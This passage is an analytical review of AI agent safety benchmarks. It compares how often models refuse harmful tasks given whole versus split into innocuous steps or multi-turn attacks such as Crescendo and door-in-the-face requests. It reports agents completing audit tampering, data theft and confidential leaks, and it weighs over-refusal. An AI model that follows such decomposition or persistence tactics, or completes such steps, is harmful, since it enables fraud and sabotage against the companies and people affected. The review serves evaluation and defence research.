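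The team wrote 101 templates by hand and generated 253 tasks from them, in eight categories that include data theft, sabotage and harassment. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the tasks. The agents use real software, such as a database and a file store, inside a sealed test environment. Some older tests, such as AgentHarm, only simulate the tools. The divided tasks have three to nine steps each, with an average of six and a total of 1,522.

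Seven agents attempted the tasks, all using the same open-source harness. In the whole version, the agent received the harmful task in one message. In the divided version, it received the steps in order, and the team erased the conversation before each new step, keeping only the changes the agent had made to files and records. This imitates a user who sends each step from a different account.

Each task has about four checks on the outcome, such as whether a particular record now exists. Scripts alone evaluate three-quarters of the checks, and a language model helps evaluate the rest. An agent completes a task only if it passes every check.

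### Refusals fell and completions rose

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, in steps | Completed, whole | Completed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
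| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when given them step by step. These six completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, changed less because it had refused few whole tasks. Refusals fell in all eight categories for every agent.

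With 253 tasks, a completion rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because many tasks share a template and the team ran the four largest models only once. The difference between whole and divided tasks is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain which of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranks higher.

The most capable models completed fewer divided tasks than smaller models in the same families. They refused more often, but this explains only part of the gap. Claude Opus 5 completed 50% of the divided tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the transcripts and attribute the lower completion rate to "overthinking".

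Some of this may be caution that stopped short of a refusal. The team counts every unfinished task as a capability failure unless the agent explicitly declined. Their list of failures includes taking the harmful action but wording the result in a way that reveals its purpose. An agent that honestly labelled a record it had altered could fall into that group, though most people would call the labelling good behaviour. We can't tell how often this happened. No single cause accounts for more than 30% of any agent's failures, and for four of the seven agents the most common cause was using the software incorrectly.

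### Easier work as well as fewer refusals

The rise in completions doesn't come only from the fall in refusals. Over three runs each, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted about 160 whole tasks between them and completed none. They completed more than 70% of the divided tasks that they accepted. The whole version states only the outcome that the user wants, so the agent has to work out a plan, while the divided version supplies one. (The 160 tasks may also have been unusually hard ones.)

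Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted enough whole tasks for a rough estimate of the two effects. It accepted 76.2% of them and completed 15.7%, so it completed about 20.6% of those it accepted. Suppose that dividing the tasks had changed only its refusals. It would then have accepted 98.2% and completed 20.6% of those:

0.982 × 0.206 = 0.202

Fewer refusals alone would have raised the agent's rate to 20.2%, but its actual rate was 32.0%. They therefore account for four to five points of the 16-point rise, and easier work for about twelve. This assumes that the whole tasks the agent refused were about as difficult as the ones it accepted.

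Fewer refusals must matter more for the other six agents. GPT-5-mini accepted only 11.7% of the tasks when given them whole, so it could have completed at most 11.7% of them step by step if it had kept refusing at the same rate.

### What the refusal rate hides

A divided task counts as refused if the agent refuses any of its steps. An agent therefore has about six chances to refuse a divided task, but only one chance to refuse a whole one. If r is the chance that it refuses a single step, and the refusals are independent, then for a task with six steps:

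share of tasks refused = 1 − (1 − r)⁶

A refusal rate of 5.5% for tasks given step by step implies that agents refused about 0.9% of the individual steps, and a rate of 16.6% implies about 3.0%. The same agents refused roughly nine in ten tasks when given them whole.

Refusals within a task probably aren't independent, since an agent that objects to one step may well object to the next, which concerns the same records. If so, the refusal rate per step would be higher for the same task-level rate. The estimate of 1% to 3% is close to the lowest possible rates, 0.9% and 2.8%, which would occur if each refused task contained exactly one refusal.

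In this test, no agent completed a task after refusing one of its steps. A single refusal might not prevent completion in practice, because the test follows a fixed list of steps and a real user can respond to a refusal.

The measure also doesn't show what an agent does before it refuses. Claude Opus 5 refused all but nine of the tasks it was given whole, but it passed 13.7% of the checks, or about 140 of 1,030. Nine average tasks have only about 37 checks in total, so roughly 100 of the passes must have come from tasks it refused. Either the agent did some of the work before refusing, or the environment already met some conditions at the start. If the agent did some of the work, its 96% refusal rate overstates how much harm the refusals prevented.

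### Were the steps harmless?

The comparison depends on each step being harmless by itself, so the team had three outside classifiers rate every step separately. Meta's classifier rated 97.3% of the steps as benign, Qwen's 96.5% and IBM's 97.0%. One person also labelled 150 of the steps and agreed with each classifier on between 94.7% and 98.7% of them.

A clean result from the classifiers is weak evidence on its own, because they may have missed something. An earlier version of Meta's classifier did little better than chance at recognising the parts of BSD's biology questions. The person's agreement is better evidence, but agreement from several people, including some who have investigated fraud or computer intrusions, would be stronger.

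The classifiers flagged the remaining 3% or so of steps, which is 41 to 53 steps depending on the classifier. If no two of those were in the same task, an agent that refused exactly these steps would refuse 16% to 21% of the divided tasks. GPT-5.6-sol refused 16.6% and Claude Opus 5 refused 14.6%, so these two agents may have refused about as often as they should have, given that they saw one step at a time. The published results don't show whether they refused the steps that the classifiers flagged.

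The team's other control was a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusal training. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks, but it also completed none and passed only 5.9% of the checks, so completing the tasks clearly took more than not refusing them.

But an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a weak baseline in 2026. The open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7% of the whole tasks. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, completed more divided tasks than either GPT-5.6-sol or Claude Opus 5. The team gave the unguarded Llama model only the whole tasks. We don't know how many it could have completed in steps, so we can't calculate the misuse uplift from the guarded models the way Brown and colleagues did for biology.

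### When the agent can see the earlier steps

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MT-AgentRisk, another benchmark that compares whole and divided tasks. It tested six models on 365 harmful tasks with five kinds of tool, including a web browser and a database. The divided versions averaged 3.2 messages, all in one conversation, so the agent could see the earlier ones. When tasks were divided, completion rates rose by 8.8 to 27.1 percentage points, with an average of 16, and refusal rates fell by 6.0 to 28.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest change on both measures.

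Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their own agents on this benchmark, which allows a direct comparison of refusal rates:

| Agent | DecompBench, whole | DecompBench, in steps | MT-AgentRisk, whole | MT-AgentRisk, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 54.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 20.3% | 7.4% |

The first two agents refused far fewer of MT-AgentRisk's whole tasks than of DecompBench's, probably because MT-AgentRisk's are less obviously harmful. They refused more of its divided tasks, even though these have about half as many steps. Converted to single messages as before, the refusal rate is about 7% or 8% on MT-AgentRisk and about 1% on DecompBench. The conversion is rougher here because an agent that can see its earlier messages won't treat each new one independently.

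Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that the steps in DecompBench are more benign than those in MT-AgentRisk because they designed the DecompBench tasks to be divisible. They may well be right, but the agents in MT-AgentRisk could also see the user's earlier requests, which gave them more reason to refuse. Because the benchmarks differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

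Li, Yu and colleagues also found that agents could refuse more divided tasks when given the same conversation. Before the test, they had each agent try out its tools in a safe environment and write notes on how each tool could cause harm. With these notes in view, refusals of divided tasks rose by 17.0 points for GPT-5.2 and 57.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a further 100 tasks that human experts had divided, the notes cut Claude's completions from 93% to 18%. Claude still completed a small set of legitimate tasks that resembled harmful ones, so the gain doesn't seem to come just from refusing everything.

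Studies outside MT-AgentRisk provide similar evidence. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 27.9% of a set of harmful computer tasks when given the original instructions, and 79.1% when given the full sequence of subtasks for each instead. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 models responded safely to an average of 95% to 100% of harmful requests stated outright, depending on the length of the text, but to only 42% to 55% when they had to infer the request from the text.

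*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a third benchmark of agents with real tools, covers harm that nobody intended but doesn't compare whole tasks with divided ones. It tested seven models on 356 tasks, in which some simulated users meant harm and others didn't. Many agents got stuck before anything unsafe could happen. In the remaining tasks, a language model judged that the agents had behaved unsafely from 49% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. These figures are probably too low, because people who checked a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs found about twice as much unsafe behaviour as the judge did.

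Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved unsafely in about 30% of tasks with a malicious user and 85.7% of tasks with a well-meaning one. A typical fault was carrying out the user's request carelessly, such as by writing a secret key into shared code. Refusal training gives little protection against this because the request itself is harmless.

The agents refused few of the benchmark's malicious tasks, too. Of the 99 that Kothamasu and colleagues picked out, GPT-5-mini refused 24.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 29.3%. Both agents refused about nine in ten DecompBench tasks when given them whole, so the refusal rate on openly harmful tasks also depends heavily on who wrote them.

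### Is it a failure to help with a harmless step?

Kothamasu and colleagues conclude that current safeguards don't reliably "reason over cumulative intent across multiple subtasks". Vijayvargiya and colleagues also saw safe steps add up to unsafe outcomes, and they want refusals to consider the whole conversation. On this view, an agent has failed if it refuses a direct request to falsify a company's accounts but carries out every step of the falsification when asked for them one at a time.

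But DecompBench erases the conversation between steps. By the fourth step, the agent has only one ordinary instruction and whatever it can find in the company's files, much like the model that receives only the question about cakes in a fresh chat.

To stop 90% of six-step tasks through refusals alone, an agent that judged each step separately would have to refuse about 32% of the steps, since 1 − 0.68⁶ is roughly 0.90. If it couldn't distinguish those steps from normal office work, it would refuse about a third of that work too.

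In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) call it a "category error" to rely on refusal training for agents. They argue that refusal suits harmful text because the harm is in the text, whereas an agent's action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user granted, which the model can't determine from its input. They propose that software outside the model restrict each action to the permissions it needs. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) similarly argues that the surrounding system should enforce safety and that an agent's actions should be judged as a whole series.

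Li and Zhao's argument doesn't fully fit DecompBench, where the user is the one who intends harm and the agent might never exceed what the user authorised. Strict permissions would still help if they also limited the user, for example by letting nobody in the sales department edit the audit log, but they wouldn't stop an accountant from misusing records that accountants have to edit. Li and Zhao's conclusion that training can't make an agent's actions safe is also too strong. Six agents refused about nine in ten of the tasks they were given whole, most likely because of their training.

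A more modest version of the argument seems right, which is that a model can't refuse a request based on information it has no access to. This fits the warning from Jones and colleagues about combinations of safe models.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. It adds that thinking in policies like this can help when users split a harmful task into "innocuous-seeming chunks". This should work when a step is unusual enough that a good share of the people who send it mean harm, or when the possible harm is so great that even one malicious user in a million is too many. The second condition could apply to parts of a biological weapons project, but hardly to updating a spreadsheet.

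The same document says that Claude behaves reasonably if it does its best with the information available, even if that information turns out to be false, and that Claude "is not the only safeguard against misuse". By that standard, most of the compliance in DecompBench is reasonable, and the mistake was expecting refusals alone to protect the company. In MT-AgentRisk, the agent could see the earlier messages, and the notes showed that it could have used them better, so it makes more sense to blame the model there.

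The agents in DecompBench still had access to the results of earlier steps in the files, and an agent that looked through them before acting might have found something suspicious, as Grok 4.6 did when it examined the data in BioSecBench-Refusal. The classifiers also flagged some of the steps as harmful. Rerunning DecompBench with the same steps in one continuous conversation would show how many of the missing refusals return when the agent can remember what it has already done.

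## Scoring whether a refusal lasts through a conversation

DecompBench doesn't measure whether a refusal lasts, because no user argues with the agent after it refuses a step. A test of persistence has to let the user reply to a refusal, so that the model must decide again.

Researchers have several ways to score whether a refusal lasts, and the choice of score can change which model looks safest. The fullest treatment is *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark that follows 13 models through long exchanges and records what happens after a first refusal.

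### Simulated companies and their rules

In BLINDSPOT, the tested model works as an agent for a simulated company. It has tools, such as file search and file sharing, and a written policy on what it may do. Another language model plays the user. In some exchanges this user has an ordinary task, and in others it tries to get the agent to break the policy. The user model sees each reply before writing its next message, so two runs of the same scenario can go differently. An exchange lasts 14.7 turns on average.

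The benchmark has 35 scenarios and 22 types of attack. Some attacks place the harmful instruction in a document or a tool's output instead of a user's message. Asif and colleagues use an attack only in scenarios where it makes sense. For example, an attack that relies on an expired approval needs a scenario with approvals.

The scenarios cover seven domains: two kinds of office workspace, finance, software operations, customer service, online shopping and governance. None involves biology, chemistry or nuclear science. Software operations comes closest to hazardous knowledge because its scenarios include secret keys and live systems, but the harm is still a breach of one company's rules. In a typical failure, the agent sends a confidential finance report to someone outside the company without a manager's approval.

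BLINDSPOT therefore measures persistence in general, and its percentages don't estimate how often a model would abandon a refusal on a question about a pathogen. Refusals on that subject may well last longer, because companies train and filter for it specifically, but the office scenarios can't confirm this.

### Five ways an exchange can end

Asif and colleagues give each exchange one of five labels:

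| Label | Policy on the action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | Allowed | The agent finished the task without breaking the policy |
| Correct refusal | Forbidden | The agent declined and did not carry out the action |
| Unsafe completion | Forbidden | The agent carried out the action or made it possible |
| Over-refusal | Allowed | The agent declined or restricted the task for no good reason |
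| Indeterminate | Either | A technical failure prevented a clear result |

The labels depend first on the record of what the agent did. Language models judge questions that the record can't settle, and people review the disputed cases. An agent may write a cautious reply after it has already shared the file, or claim to have shared a file that it never touched. When the team used only the agent's final reply, the labels matched those from the full procedure 71% of the time and missed 22% of the unsafe completions. (The full procedure is the standard here, so this doesn't show how often it is itself wrong.)

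Most of the scores are simple shares of these labels:

unsafe completion rate = unsafe completions / adversarial exchanges

correct refusal rate = correct refusals / adversarial exchanges

For ordinary exchanges, the equivalents are the benign completion rate and the over-refusal rate. A combined score rewards a model for being both useful and safe:

safety calibration score = √(benign completion rate × (1 − unsafe completion rate))

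Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72% of ordinary tasks and ended 4% of adversarial exchanges unsafely, so it scores √(0.72 × 0.96), or about 0.83. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B ended 7% of adversarial exchanges unsafely but completed 97% of ordinary tasks, so it scores 0.95.

None of these scores shows whether a model changed its mind. For that, Asif and colleagues use the post-refusal failure rate:

post-refusal failure rate = exchanges first refused that later ended in unsafe completion / exchanges first refused

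"First refused" means that the agent declined when the forbidden request first came up, which may be several turns into the exchange.

### How many refusals held

For every 100 adversarial exchanges, nine of the 13 models did as follows. The fourth column is the second minus the third.

| Model | First refused | Later failed | Refusals that held | Post-refusal failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
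| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 4 | 77 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 6 | 70 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 7 | 67 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 11 | 57 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 15 | 42 | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 17 | 33 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 17 | 23 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 | 17 | 19 | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76 exchanges and later failed in 8% of them, or about six, so about 70 refusals held. GPT-4o initially refused in 57 and later failed in more than a quarter of them, which leaves about 42. The gap between the two models is 19 exchanges if scoring stops at the first refusal, but about 28 by the end of the conversation.

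The other 30 exchanges with Claude Opus 4.6 weren't all failures. When a document contains a malicious instruction, for example, the right response is often to ignore it and finish the user's task, so the agent has nothing to refuse.

### When a model refuses little to begin with

The post-refusal failure rate can mislead because it is a share of the exchanges in which a model first refused, and that number differs between models. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused and then complied in 17 of every 100 exchanges. Their rates differ, at 34%, 43% and 47%, only because they first refused in 50, 40 and 36 of every 100 exchanges, respectively.

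A model that refused one exchange in 100, stuck to that refusal, and complied with the other 99 would have a post-refusal failure rate of 0%.

Mistral Large 3 has the worst rate in the table, but weak persistence is a fairly small part of its problem. It ended 58 of every 100 adversarial exchanges unsafely, and only 12 of those had begun with a refusal. If it had kept to every refusal, the total would have fallen to 46. GPT-4o ended 22 of every 100 unsafely, 15 of them after a refusal, so perfect persistence would have cut its total to seven. Improving persistence could therefore prevent a much larger share of GPT-4o's unsafe endings, even though Mistral's rate is more than twice as high.

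The models also differed in which exchanges they initially refused. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests is scored only on whether it keeps refusing those, while a more cautious model is also scored on borderline ones. It would be fairer to compare two models on the exchanges that both initially refused.

A small denominator makes the rate less precise too. Asif and colleagues report whole percentages without margins of error. If each model had 200 adversarial exchanges, Mistral's 60% would be calculated from 40 refusals, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 would be calculated from 152 refusals, with a margin of about four points.

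Some of the published figures conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly failed after a refusal in 6% of adversarial exchanges, but its unsafe completion rate, which should include those failures, is only 4%. The figures for all three GPT-5.6 models conflict in the same way. Llama 3.3 70B reportedly completed 97% of ordinary tasks and over-refused 10%, which add up to more than 100% even though each exchange has only one label. The team may have taken the figures from separate sets of runs, in which case the subtractions for Mistral and GPT-4o are only approximate.

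Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and small differences between the leading models mean little. If the 4% is correct, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6's post-refusal failure rate is at most about 5% (4/76), the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Errors of a few points wouldn't close the gap between these models and Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral Large 3.

### Other measures of persistence

The simplest alternative is the share of exchanges that end in refusal. It has the same denominator for every model, but it leaves out everything before the end. A model that refused throughout scores the same as one that did half the harmful work and then stopped, as Claude Opus 5 may have done on some DecompBench tasks. And when an exchange doesn't end in refusal, the measure can't show whether the model refused at first and later complied or never refused at all.

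Testers can also count the turns until a model first complies. The average can be misleading, even though a late failure seems better than an early one, because it covers only the conversations in which the model complied. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this in *MUSE*. They ran automated attacks of up to ten turns on six models, using 200 harmful goals in 15 categories, only some of which concern hazardous knowledge.

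Wang and colleagues ran one of the attacks, Crescendo, in its usual form and in a modified one. When the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the modified version took 4.5 turns on average and the original took 5.8. Successful attacks on the other five models also took fewer turns with the modified version. But the modified version succeeded against Claude in 11% of conversations, compared with 13% for the original, and when Wang and colleagues included the unsuccessful conversations, they found no evidence that the modified attack worked sooner or more often.

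Suppose model A complies in 10 of 100 conversations, always at turn 2, and model B complies in 80, always at turn 6. Judged by average turns to compliance, A looks three times as weak. A better method is to calculate, for each of the ten turns, the share of all conversations in which the model has complied by then, and average the ten results:

- A: (1 × 0% + 9 × 10%) / 10 = 9%
- B: (5 × 0% + 5 × 80%) / 10 = 40%

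Wang and colleagues use a measure of this kind. It also works for a model that never complies, which has no average number of turns to compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never fully complied under another of the attacks, so the table of average turns has a blank for the best result in the study.

The number of turns also depends on what counts as compliance. With the original Crescendo, 28.5% of conversations reached full compliance and another 44.1% reached only partial compliance, so the success rate is 28.5% if only full compliance counts and 72.6% if partial compliance counts too. The automated judge was not very reliable at telling the two apart. In a sample that people also labelled, they agreed with only 58% of its "full compliance" labels.

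The shortest test of persistence has just two turns. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, applied it to small open models that had undergone unlearning. They asked about 1,200 biology questions from WMDP without answer options. Whenever a model declined, usually by saying that it didn't know, they asked once whether it was sure. They then calculated two scores:

second-turn consistency = questions refused in both turns / questions refused in the first

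two-round refusal rate = first-turn refusal rate × second-turn consistency

| Model version | Refused at first | Refused in both turns | Second-turn consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| Unlearned, then trained to say "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| Unlearned, then adjusted with the team's own method | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |

Consistency has the same weakness as the post-refusal failure rate. The original model, which tried to answer almost everything, scores higher than both of the unlearned versions in the table. The two-round rate avoids this problem because it counts all the questions, like BLINDSPOT's number of refusals that held. But a two-round rate of 26% could come from a model that refuses 26% of questions in both rounds, or from one that refuses 63% at first and drops many of those refusals in the second round. Testers should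 therefore publish the first-turn rate as well.

This study is closer to hazardous knowledge than BLINDSPOT because it uses WMDP's questions, but its refusals are of a different kind. Gu and colleagues were testing whether models are honest about what they have forgotten, rather than whether they withhold hazardous knowledge. A model that takes back "I don't know" hasn't disclosed anything by doing so, and after successful unlearning it may have nothing to disclose.

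All these measures cover a single conversation, but a user who is refused can start again. Asif and colleagues therefore also measured the share of scenario-attack pairings that produced at least one unsafe completion over repeated runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 5% with one run to 18% with ten, and for GPT-4o it rose from 23% to 51%.

If every pairing had the same 5% chance of failure in each run, about 40% of them would have failed at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Only 18% did, so the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 seem to be concentrated in a minority of situations. A developer could find and fix those, but a persistent user could also find them.

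### Do refusals wear away?

In BLINDSPOT, every model had a higher unsafe completion rate when conversations could last longer. GPT-4o's rate was 5% with one turn, 11% with up to four, 17% with up to eight and 22% at full length. This doesn't necessarily mean that refusals weaken as a conversation goes on.

However, a longer exchange gives a model more chances to fail, so the total would rise even if the risk at each turn stayed the same. For GPT-4o, the risk per turn seems to have fallen:

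| Turns | Still safe beforehand, of 100 | New failures | Approximate risk per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 to 4 | 95 | 6 | 2% |
| 5 to 8 | 89 | 6 | 2% |
| 9 to the end | 83 | 5 | 1% |

The last row assumes about seven further turns, in line with the average length. The whole calculation assumes that the shorter exchanges resemble the openings of the longer ones. The risk could fall even if GPT-4o didn't become firmer, because the exchanges most likely to fail would fail early, leaving those less likely to fail. Asif and colleagues also traced 16 unsafe exchanges turn by turn. Failures came later in these, with none in the first four turns and half by turn 11, but 16 exchanges are too few to settle when failures tend to occur.

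The results from MUSE also count against the idea that refusals simply weaken as a conversation gets longer. Direct requests obtained full compliance 3.1% of the time on average, compared with 28.5% for Crescendo, which builds up a conversation. But PAIR, which sends every prompt without any earlier messages, reached 74.8%. It had up to ten attempts at each goal, so repeated attempts can overcome a refusal without a long conversation.

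Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, compared single-turn and multi-turn tests more directly. They gave the harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark to eight open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the single-turn version, they scored the model's first response. In the multi-turn version, the model worked on the task until it stopped, and they measured the share of runs that ended in refusal.

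Refusal rates in the single-turn and multi-turn versions differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn version and four less often. Much of the average comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 7.5% of tasks in the single-turn version and 31.6% in the multi-turn one. Without it, the average difference is 3.8 points. Results on individual tasks were also mostly similar in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.82.

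This suggests that a refusal doesn't weaken just because an agent takes more steps. It doesn't show what happens when a user keeps pressing, because no user did so here. The two versions also used different prompts and tools, and Rodríguez and colleagues don't treat the comparison as controlled. Cisco addressed the question more directly by testing each of fifteen commercial models with both single prompts and whole conversations.

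Whether a model had tools affected refusals far more than the number of turns did. Qwen3-32B refused 96.8% of the harmful tasks when answering in prose, but only 29.5% when given the relevant tools and told to use them. Across the eight models, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the team checked for tool calls in one setting and used a language model judge in the other. Still, the gap is another reason not to apply BLINDSPOT's rates, which come from agents with tools, to someone asking a chatbot about biology.

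### A request that follows a refused one

A refusal stays in the conversation, so it may affect how the model answers the next request. Jordan (2026) tested this on nine commercial models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. "Door in the face" is the social psychology finding that people who have just refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one.

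Jordan used 60 requests, each for one critical opinion about a class of real institutions. None involved hazardous knowledge. Each model received every request ten times on its own and ten times after a larger version of it, which the models usually refused. Two language models from other companies judged each reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both agreed.

| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after the larger request |
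|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

A refused request made four Claude models more willing to answer the next request, but made Claude Haiku 4.5 and the largest OpenAI and Google models in the test less willing. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change.

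Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned nearly half of its refusals in BLINDSPOT but became more cautious after a refusal in Jordan's test. Jordan's test had one follow-up request about opinions, whereas BLINDSPOT had long exchanges about company rules. The persistence of refusals may therefore vary with the subject and length of the exchange, and a single score for each model could hide this.

Jordan also tried a harmless factual question as the first message, and all nine models became less likely to answer the request that followed, by about 18 points on average. If conversation simply eroded caution, the models should have become more likely to answer.

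The increase for the four Claude models didn't appear with the refused requests that Jordan collected from public benchmarks, most of which were for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan tested six models on requests that each model refused only some of the time. None complied significantly more often after refusing a larger request, and Claude Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. These estimates are rough because each request was tried only once per condition. They also exclude the openly harmful prompts, which Jordan used only for initial screening, so the effect on requests for hazardous knowledge is still unknown.

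Jordan could measure the effect of a refusal because the models also received the same final request with nothing before it. The post-refusal failure rate has no such comparison. GPT-4o fails in 27% of the exchanges it first refused, but we can't tell whether it would have failed more or less often if it had received the final request alone.

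## Fifteen commercial models tested with single prompts and conversations

A persistence score covers only what happens after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by the networking company Cisco in May 2026, makes a broader comparison of how often attackers succeed with one message and in a conversation. It tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and concluded that a model's results with single prompts are a poor guide to its results in conversation.

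Cisco also sells AI Defense, a product that adds safeguards to models, so the company benefits when models look unsafe on their own. Cisco's summary of the study ends by recommending that kind of safeguard.

Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 per model. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that got a harmful result. The prompts covered harmful content in general, including hate speech, profanity and murder, so the success rates aren't specific to hazardous knowledge.

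Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversation. Nine of the models did as follows:

| Model | Single prompts | In conversation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
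| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had rates between 12% and 16% in conversation.

All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite failed about 15 times as often as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts. In conversations it had the lowest failure rate of all the models tested, though the difference between it and Claude is small enough to be due to chance.

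The attacks used five families of strategy, one of which divides a goal into smaller requests. Average success rates ranged from 20.04% for the weakest family to 29.89% for the strongest. Within each family, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points, so success depended far more on the model than on the strategy.

An earlier Cisco study suggests that dividing a request has no special advantage when the model can see the whole conversation. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models. Single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, and conversations 64.21%. Conversations that divided the request succeeded about 65% of the time, almost exactly the overall rate. (Cisco describes the rise in that study as twofold to tenfold, but its own figures give between 1.7 and 8.5 times.)

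### Whether the two scores are comparable

Conley and Chang don't say that the single prompts and the conversations had the same goals, and they sort the two under different headings. In the 2025 study, Cisco drew single prompts at random from a private database and built the conversations around 96 preset goals. The 2026 test probably worked similarly, since it had about 97 conversations per model.

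Testing different goals could change the scores a great deal. In the 2026 conversations, attacks succeeded in 46 of 75 attempts on the subject of murder but only two of 54 on bomb threats. Company policies also affect the scores. Profanity and "specialized advice" had some of the highest success rates for single prompts, and some companies may allow more of both.

Many of the single prompts use tricks to get past a refusal, and Cisco's team deliberately included adversarial prompts with high success rates. The 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore not the rate at which it answers openly harmful questions. The choice of prompts may also explain the Nova results. If those models are weak against a few of the tricks in the prompt bank, they would fail many single prompts and do better against an attacker who uses other methods.

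A conversation also gives the attacker more chances. Suppose that every message in a five-message conversation had the same chance of success as one of Cisco's single prompts, and that the messages were independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0219)⁵ = 0.105

That is about 10%, and the real figure was 11%. The same calculation for other models gives:

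| Model | Expected from five chances | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 25% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 75% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 99% | 31% |

This estimate is crude because the messages in a conversation aren't independent and don't resemble the single prompts. Five messages is also at the low end, since conversations in the 2025 study averaged five to ten turns. But the estimate shows that extra attempts alone could produce nearly all of the rise for three of these models and about half of it for GPT-5.4. The rise still matters in practice because a real user can keep trying, but neither it nor the MUSE results show that models become less likely to refuse as a conversation goes on.

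### What counts as an attack, and as a success

There were about 4.8 attacks per conversation, which is confusing because Conley and Chang define an attack as an attempt that can itself run over several turns. Most likely, a "conversation" is one goal and the attacks are separate attempts at it, one for each family of strategy. This is consistent with most categories having exactly five attacks per model.

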